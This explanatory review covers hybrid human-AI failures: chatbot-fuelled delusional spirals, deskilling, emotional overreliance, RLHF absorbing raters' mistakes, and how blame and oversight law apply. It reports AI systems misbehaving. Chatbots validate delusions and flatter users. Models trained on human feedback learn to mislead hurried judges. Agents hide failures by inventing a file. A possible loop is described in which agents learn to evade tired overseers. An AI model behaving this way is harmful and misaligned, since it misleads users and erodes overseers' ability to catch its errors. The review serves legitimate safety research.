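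Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. This is consistent with the simulation in which a chatbot spread a false belief by choosing which true statements to present. The distortion also grew over the course of most of these conversations. In one group of severe cases, users first suspected that someone was watching them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users added each confirmation to a growing conspiracy theory.

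The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their values, and these users often showed signs of regret. People can regret a message they have sent, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to give the conversation a thumbs down. Training a model on such ratings may therefore make it more sycophantic.

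The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they may have missed beliefs that developed over several conversations, and a spiral can last for months. They could also count a belief as adopted only if the user gave some sign of it. But the rates could instead be too high, because real cases are so rare that even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would outnumber them. In validation, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that standard is too loose to show how many of the severe cases were real. The figures also cover only one company's chatbot, whose users may differ from those of its competitors.

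### Shared madness and distributed delusion

Psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), in which one person takes on another's delusion. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to chatbots in *Technological folie à deux*. On their account, users tend, for example, to give too much weight to evidence that fits their beliefs and to see a mind behind fluent text. The chatbot tends to agree and readily adapts its style and role to the conversation. These tendencies reinforce each other, and a user who finds the chatbot more understanding than other people may stop seeing the friends who would have disagreed.

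Dohnány and colleagues say they are not attributing beliefs to the chatbot, only the ability to play the role of someone who has them, which weakens the comparison. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classical description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and in many of the reported cases the idea came from the user. The label is best taken as a figure of speech for mutual reinforcement, not as a diagnosis.

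*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) offers an account in which only the user has to hold the false belief. It draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can take place partly in the tools people use. Someone who relies on a notebook to remember appointments has, in a sense, put part of their memory in it, so an error in the notebook is also an error in their memory. Osler argues that people who routinely think with a chatbot can come to hallucinate *with* it, whereas the usual worry is that it hallucinates *at* them.

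A chatbot can introduce an error into the user's thinking, or it can affirm and elaborate a delusion that the user already has. Osler's example of the second is Jaswant Singh Chail, who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II and whose chatbot encouraged him. Unlike a notebook, which can only store a delusion, a chatbot can also tell the user that the delusion is true. Osler considers chatbots unusually seductive because they serve both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person who agrees with the user.

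This account fits the logs better than shared madness does, because it explains how the user and the chatbot can build an elaborate theory together without the chatbot believing any of it. But it only describes the cases and doesn't predict who will spiral or how often.

A sceptic can argue that prior illness is a sufficient explanation. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and those technologies shaped the content of the delusions without necessarily causing them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that nobody knows what condition, if any, the person had in most reported cases. Torres had no history of mental illness, according to Chandra and colleagues, but he was already taking ketamine, which can distort a person's sense of reality. Moore, in Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, says that chatbots' enthusiasm can destabilise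 "a user who is primed for delusion".

However, a user's vulnerability and the chatbot's influence can both be causes. In the invoice example, the firm paid twice because of both the program's settings and the clerk's habits. Similarly, an illness might have stayed mild, or taken a less dangerous form, if the chatbot had disagreed with the user. The sceptic is right that the logs can't show how often the chatbot made such a difference, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without one.

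The opposite objection is that sycophancy explains enough. Sycophancy can be tested without a user, so a spiral would just be the harm a machine fault causes when a user believes the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues' simulations give this some support, since removing sycophancy almost eliminated spirals. Mehta and colleagues' results count against it. If a chatbot sustains a delusion more by staying consistent with its own earlier replies than by agreeing with the user, making it less agreeable would not be enough once it had given a bad reply. Neither fault determines which belief grows or how firmly the user ends up holding it, because that depends on what the user brings to the conversation and whether they return to it.

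### What simulated users can show

Researchers can't ethically try to make someone delusional, so developers mostly test their models on simulated users. The simplest kind is a fixed script, which makes models easy to compare because each one receives the same messages. Au Yeung and colleagues used a script and scored how far each model confirmed delusions on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.42. Models confirmed delusions more often when the user only hinted at them than when the user stated them outright.

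A model that scores better on a scripted test can still be unsafe in long conversations. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in logs of conversations with GPT-5, though they had too few of these conversations to compare the model with GPT-4o.

Researchers can use a second model to simulate a user who reacts to the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each began with the employee wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A higher rating for either speaker's message predicted a higher rating for the other's next message.

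This shows that the model can produce the loop, but the researchers built in part of it by telling each simulated employee how paranoid to be and giving each chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. Some of the mutual influence may also be the same kind of drift as in the "spiritual bliss" conversations. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about how people think. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were also a poor guide to real people.

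Mehta and colleagues recommend basing tests on real delusional conversations, either by replaying them or by training simulated users on them. They also want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. A tester could insert a chatbot reply that endorses a delusion and check whether the chatbot then corrects it or builds on it. This test requires no assumptions about the user because it measures only how the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones.

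Measuring the chatbot's influence on the user requires real people, but they don't need to be delusional. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that doesn't, have them discuss a harmless factual question over several sessions, and record how sure they are after each reply. This would show how much weight people give to a chatbot's agreement, which researchers have to assume in the simulations.

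## How long use changes the person and the model

A conversation can change what someone believes in an afternoon, but other changes take months of use. People who let a system do part of a job get less practice at that part, and training a model on people's reactions gradually fits it to whatever those people approve of.

Slow changes also complicate the comparison between the person alone, the system alone and the two together. In the invoice example, the clerk alone caught nine duplicates out of ten. After a year of not looking up past invoices, the clerk might catch only five alone. Suppose the firm then improves the program's settings, and the two together catch seven. The program helps compared with what the clerk can do alone now, but does harm compared with what the clerk could do alone a year earlier.

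### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill by letting a system do the work that uses it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from *upskilling inhibition*, in which someone never acquires the skill because the system handles the cases they would have learned from. Bainbridge's plant operators were at risk of deskilling, while a trainee doctor who has always worked with a program's suggestions is at risk of upskilling inhibition and has no earlier level of skill to recover.

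The review found very little measurement. The 22 medical papers in its systematic part were interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Some of these papers described deskilling as a result of overreliance, and others described it as a cause. Both could be right, since a doctor who stops checking the AI's output gets out of practice and is then less able to check it.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The study compared colonoscopies from the three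 months before the program's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The rate was 25.3% on days when the program was on. Someone who looked only at the second period would credit the program with a gain of almost three points, although the same doctors had scored higher without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, some randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of these programs.

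But both later rates were lower than the earlier one, which could also mean that something else had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two groups of patients.

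*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further published criticisms. One is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But they found only about six per 100 procedures, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detection program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

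| Doctors | Before | With the program | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the program was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using their program on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The effect may therefore be temporary. The doctors may have kept their ability to see adenomas but looked less hard on days without the program because they were used to it pointing them out.

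That seems plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out lasting harm. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The program also didn't improve their detection while they had it, so they may have been ignoring it, in which case they wouldn't have become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

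The Polish study is the main direct evidence so far that AI has deskilled doctors. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other. A retrospective study of only six doctors points the other way for trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with a detection program later had better quality measures.

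### Learning with the answer at hand

Experiments on learning are easier to run because researchers can start with people who don't yet have the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn Trio, a code library that helps a program handle several tasks at once. The library was new to all of them, and some were randomly assigned an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python at least weekly. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

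Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which was not statistically significant, so on average they learned less without saving much time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is the skill a programmer most needs when supervising a coding agent.

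Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use it, so those who delegated everything may have been less interested in learning from the start. Each pattern of use also comes from only a handful of people.

Larger experiments show a similar pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them.

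The researchers noticed that this comparison was unfair because they had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet that cutoff by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they used a short test without AI to decide whom to keep, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

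The control group had just worked through 11 problems unaided, while most of the AI group had asked for answers. The result therefore shows what people lose by missing a little practice, and perhaps how it feels to go back to working unaided. This is hardly deskilling, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, and the result doesn't show what a year of such sessions would do.

The harm depends partly on how the AI helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better on mathematics practice problems, but worse than other pupils once the AI was taken away. A tutoring version that guided pupils largely removed this harm.

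A manager may not notice the missing skill, because the work looks fine while AI is available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds, with AI available only in the second. Those who used it were slower in the third round than their second-round results suggested, while those who had not used it were faster than theirs suggested. A firm that judges its staff by their work with AI will therefore tend to overestimate how well they could take over from it.

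### Depending on a chatbot for comfort

People can also come to depend on a system emotionally. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

With a diagnosis, relying on the AI is a mistake if its answer is wrong. Comfort has no right answer, so Nguyen and colleagues needed another way to say when reliance becomes excessive. They distinguish three things:

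- *Emotional reliance* is the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and for help in managing their feelings. It is not a problem in itself.
- *Emotional overreliance* is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy.
- *Relational harm* is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, such as distress, loss of confidence or withdrawal from other people.

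Defining overreliance separately from harm lets researchers measure how often the two occur together. If harm were part of the definition, every case of overreliance would involve harm. Nguyen and colleagues drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They then labelled 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play.

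At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but only 10.5% of all conversations contained a visible harm, so at least 60 of the 72 showed no visible harm. Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The 63.2% probably overstates how common emotional overreliance is. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life, and the most frequent was sharing private matters. Neither is compulsive or exclusive, and neither is a loss of autonomy. The most clearly exclusive or compulsive behaviours were rare. In five conversations users claimed an exclusive bond, in five they said they had no need to talk to other people, and in one they returned compulsively. Nguyen and colleagues treat the behaviours as warning signs and say that no single one establishes dependence.

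The lists of behaviours and harms also overlap in one place, because the first includes "emotional dependence" and the second includes "dependency". When the two occur together, the annotators may just have labelled the same thing twice.

In one of the harmful cases, a man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and the chatbot asked for his name. He became angry and demanded that it respond like a human being. Such an ordinary question would have been harmless to someone only trying out the app, but it hurt this user because of what he expected from the chatbot. The harm is therefore hybrid, even though the clumsy reply is easy to reproduce.

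These conversations provide little evidence of how dependence develops. Among the 63 people whose logs had usable dates, half had a history of about two and a half hours or less. A log can't show whether someone stopped seeing friends unless they mention it. To find out whether reliance turns into overreliance, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, preferably alongside a similar group without a companion app.

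Automatic monitoring wouldn't fill this gap yet. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models as detectors of 14 behaviours. The models did reasonably well on 12 but never detected the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others.

### How raters' mistakes get into a model

A chatbot's manner with its users comes partly from training on people's judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form it has four steps:

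1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, the rater, picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what raters will pick.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

In the usual version, the scores are related to the raters' choices by

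chance that raters pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time, the confident answer gets a score about 0.85 higher. In the four steps, neither answer is checked against the truth unless the rater does it.

Random mistakes, such as a rater sometimes clicking the wrong button, narrow the gap in ratings between good and bad answers but don't reverse it. When many raters err in the same direction, however, the reward model can't distinguish their shared mistake from a real preference.

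Suppose raters judge answers one at a time, approving 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 70% of the time. Its approval rate is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%

The approval rate would rise to 81% if the model became right 85% of the time. It would also rise to 81% if accuracy stayed at 70% but wrong answers became so polished that raters approved 60% of them. The developer would see the same improvement in both cases, but in the second, the share of approved answers that are wrong would rise from 12.5% to 22%. If polish is easier to learn than accuracy, training will tend to produce polish.

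Wen and colleagues tested for this in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People with only a few minutes per item judged models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted more of their wrong answers. The researchers had not asked the models to mislead anyone. The models were weak by today's standards, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but the experiment showed that the second route in the example can occur.

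Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had millions of users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of case reports on AI behaviour modelled on medical ones, describes how the updated model praised ordinary messages, confirmed false statements and gave up correct positions under slight pressure.

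Jeong calls the case "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment. On this reading, OpenAI kept training the model on human feedback to make it more helpful, and each round made it more sycophantic. Jeong bases this interpretation on published accounts, not an experiment. OpenAI's more specific explanation was that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

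The two cases involve different human weaknesses. The people in the experiment wanted correct answers but couldn't recognise them in the time they had. Many of ChatGPT's users could have recognised flattery, but they were rating whether they liked a reply. More time or training would help with the first problem but not much with the second. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort someone's view of reality received more thumbs up than average, so ratings from Claude's users have the same weakness.

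### From careless approval to training

A third weakness is that a person may approve something without looking at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these approvals could also shape models. An overseer who has approved hundreds of an agent's requests gets tired and starts to accept any plan that reads well. If the developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent may come to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Those make problems harder to notice, so later approvals are even less careful.

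Slow changes in the person could also change the model. An overseer who has lost a skill, or never learned it, approves more wrong actions even when alert. For example, programmers who learned little about debugging because an assistant wrote their code would be poor judges of the next assistant's code, and their approvals could be used to train that assistant.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and argue for it without testing it. Some of its steps are well supported. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on people's judgements can make its errors harder for people to see. The GPT-4o case suggests that users' everyday reactions can noticeably affect a model once a developer trains on them.

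The middle step, in which users' clicks train the agent, is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues say that companies often judge agents by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval, but the sources they cite for this are about evaluating agents, not training them. A click on "allow" also differs from a thumbs up, because it may only mean the user wants the work to continue. A developer who knows this can leave such clicks out of the training data. The last step, in which a smoother agent makes its overseers even less careful, is also conjecture.

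The loop also occurs only if the overseer is careless in a way that makes approval depend on something other than whether the action is right. If an overseer approves everything, every action earns the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the approvals. For example, a tired user might approve short, confident plans at once but question any plan that mentions a doubt. An agent trained on those responses would learn to leave out its doubts, which are what the user most needs to see.

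Mitchell and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that an agent predicts what its overseer won't inspect and keeps its failures there. They cite research in which agents hid failures from their users, for example by making up a file they couldn't obtain. This research shows that agents can conceal failures, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from careless approvals.

To test the central claim, a developer could train one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from the same reviewers after several hours of work, then have fresh reviewers look for errors in the output of both. If the loop is real, the fresh reviewers should miss more of the second copy's errors. For agents already in use, Mitchell and colleagues propose the less direct method of tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its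 user shows signs of fatigue. They also want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent before using those approvals for training.

### Whether the failure is still hybrid

The raters' mistakes remain in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after training has finished. An engineer can get the withdrawn version of GPT-4o to agree with a false statement sent from a text file. By the test used so far, its sycophancy is therefore a machine fault, even though it needed people to arise.

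A fault isn't hybrid just because it has a human origin. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from and chose the training methods. If a human origin were enough, nearly every fault in a language model would be hybrid, and the word would no longer distinguish a misread invoice from a double payment.

In Jeong's case reports, one behaviour can have both a distal cause, such as training on ratings, and a proximal mechanism that produces it at the time. This suggests treating the history as two failures. In the first, raters approved flattering or wrong answers and the developer trained the model on their approval. This failure was hybrid because it needed both the raters' judgements and a model that adapted to them. It produced the second failure, a machine fault that can now occur with nobody present.

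The two failures need different repairs. OpenAI could remove the fault by going back to the earlier version, but the next update could have had the same fault if OpenAI had collected the same kind of ratings and used them in the same way. Someone who recorded only "sycophantic model" would have no reason to look at the ratings.

The model's persuasiveness is harder to classify than its sycophancy. An engineer can establish that an answer is wrong without involving anyone else, but whether it is convincing depends on who reads it. Wen and colleagues' model had adapted to people in a hurry, and a specialist with more time might not have been convinced. Persuasiveness can therefore disappear when the users change, even if the model stays the same. The wrong answers are machine faults, and people's acceptance of them is overreliance, which by definition needs a person.

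Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are also replacing some human raters with AI ones. If an AI rater rewards flattery as much as people do, the training failure doesn't directly require a person, though the AI rater may have learned to reward flattery from people. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one on human ratings and one on AI ratings, and comparing how sycophantic they become.

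The division into two failures works best when training ends before use begins. If a developer keeps updating a chatbot on its users' reactions, the users who receive flattering replies also supply the ratings used to train the next version. An engineer who tests the current version will still find a machine fault, but that test won't show whether the fault is growing. To find out, the engineer would need to compare successive versions and the ratings used to train each one.

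## Who is blamed when person and system fail together

The invoice firm's manager will want to know who let the double payment happen. The payment record includes the name of the clerk who approved the invoice, but not of whoever set the program to mark doubtful invoices "pay". If the manager reprimands the clerk and leaves the settings alone, the next clerk will probably pay a bill twice too.

### The moral crumple zone

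Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little power to control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also left a faulty filter in service for weeks. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

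Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and this one did. Nobody certifies the autopilot and the pilot together, so if the fault lies in how they interact, only the pilot is left to blame.

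The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes. Elish objects that the public heard mostly about those mistakes and much less about the people who designed and managed the systems.

This kind of misplaced blame needs a person by definition. If a plant with no operators fails, people may blame the wrong engineer or the wrong company, but they can't blame an operator. Comparing the person alone, the system alone and the two together can't reveal this failure, because the comparison measures output and the blame comes later. Misplaced blame can follow a pure machine fault. If the program misreads an amount and the clerk has four seconds per invoice, the firm may still hold the clerk responsible.

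Naming an overseer ensures that there is always someone to blame, but the person blamed doesn't have to be in charge of the system. Drivers of other cars often ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars, and Google blamed human drivers for nearly all of its cars' accidents. Elish suggests that the test cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected.

The operator does not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. Their reports came nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. That is plausible, but a few well-known accidents can't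 show how often moral crumple zones occur, and Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### What followed the Uber crash

The day after the crash in Tempe, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. In 2019 a county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

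Uber settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state. Chiodo and colleagues' claim that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way is therefore too strong. But the terms of the settlement were private, and no court ruled on whether Uber was at fault.

The driver only partly fits Elish's description. She was streaming a show, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Her conviction does not imply that Uber did nothing wrong, because a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant broke the law, not how to divide the blame. Still, the driver is the only party found guilty in the public record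 of the case.

Elish also questions whether the job was reasonable, given decades of evidence that people are bad at taking over in an emergency. Google stopped pursuing cars that would hand control to a person in difficult situations because it decided it couldn't make the handover work.

### When a human decision counts as one

European law sets some rules before anything goes wrong. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

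The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person to the process, even one who does very little. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

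The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision. The lender had made the decision but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the judges relied on the German court's description of how closely lenders followed the scores. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the scoring company and not just the lender. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because responsibility shifts from the person who made the last decision towards the company that shaped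 it.

The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA violated Article 22, although Chiodo and colleagues say that SCHUFA did. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to determine whether a national exception made the scoring lawful.

The ruling also leaves open how much influence a score must have to meet the "strongly" standard. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may check each applicant's income and debts and nearly always reach the same conclusion. To find out which, the lender could have staff record a decision before they see the score, then count how often they change it afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's data protection authority that a reviewer should weigh up and interpret the output before applying it, but a lender can't show from its refusal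 rate alone that its staff do this.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still change, as the European Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

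### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR rule depends on whether a person really decided. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns whether a person *could* oversee the system. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

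- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

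Laws rarely name a psychological bias, as this one does, but making people aware of a bias does little to correct it. The doctors in Pakistan scored lower when the advice contained errors, even though they had been trained to evaluate it. The power to stop a system also does little good without time to use it. The Uber driver could have braked at any moment, but the car's warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

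Chiodo and colleagues argue that "effective" oversight must mean more than trivial monitoring, in which a person can only let the system proceed or stop it. They add that the law doesn't specify what would be enough, and they worry that it expects overseers to protect people's rights without being able to explain the system's output. Article 14 is about how providers design systems, so it doesn't make the overseer liable for every missed error. But according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, how closely a person followed the oversight instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A firm could therefore use an overseer's failure to follow instructions as evidence against them, even if nobody could realistically have followed those instructions.

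As of December 2026, the Article 14 duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

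Systems already on the market before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

### Whether explanation and responsibility conflict

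Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to encourage involved interaction, in which the person's answers repeatedly change what the system does next. They think this makes the process easier to explain but unavoidably makes responsibility harder to assign.

Suppose a lender receives a single credit score from an AI system and refuses the loan. It is clear what the lender did, but not why the score was low. Now suppose the system asks the lender ten questions while it works out the score. The log records much more of what went into the result, but each answer affected the next question, and each question may have changed how the lender saw the applicant. If the refusal was unjust, it may be impossible to tell which step caused it.

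The difficulty is greater for early answers than for late ones. In the formal model, the machine is deterministic, so an investigator with a full log could rerun it with one answer changed. Changing the tenth answer leads straight to a new score, so its effect is known. Changing the third may lead to questions that the lender never answered, and the investigator would have to guess the replies.

More exchanges can also make responsibility clearer. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a credit system in which the lender answers questions, including whether the applicant's postcode is relevant. If the lender says yes and the system then discriminates against a poor district, the log shows both why this happened and who approved the use of postcodes. If the system gave only a single score, people outside the scoring company might not know that it had used postcodes at all.

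A simple arrangement can also put responsibility in the wrong place. The one person who could have stopped the Uber car was easy to blame partly because that person was easy to identify. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and oppose making the overseer a scapegoat in any of the three arrangements. Their trade-off is therefore better understood as a tendency. Long exchanges often make it harder to trace the effect of one person's input, but Chiodo and colleagues haven't shown that every gain in explanation makes responsibility less clear.

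The law can also assign responsibility without tracing the cause. In Britain, some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. A 2006 law then let a victim recover full damages from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others. Chiodo and colleagues suggest similar treatment for those who overwork an overseer or train a system on badly biased data.

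Dividing the damages would be harder in AI cases. Years of exposure are easy to count, but there is no similar measure of how much a confusing screen or a tired reviewer contributed to a loss. In the double payment, either a careful clerk or a well-configured program would have prevented the whole loss, so the clerk and the program could each be said to have caused 100% of it. Letting the victim recover everything from one party spares the victim this problem, but the firm and its supplier would still have to argue over their shares.

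### Whether a weak check is better than none

A more basic objection is that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed systems look acceptable. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. Green concluded that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

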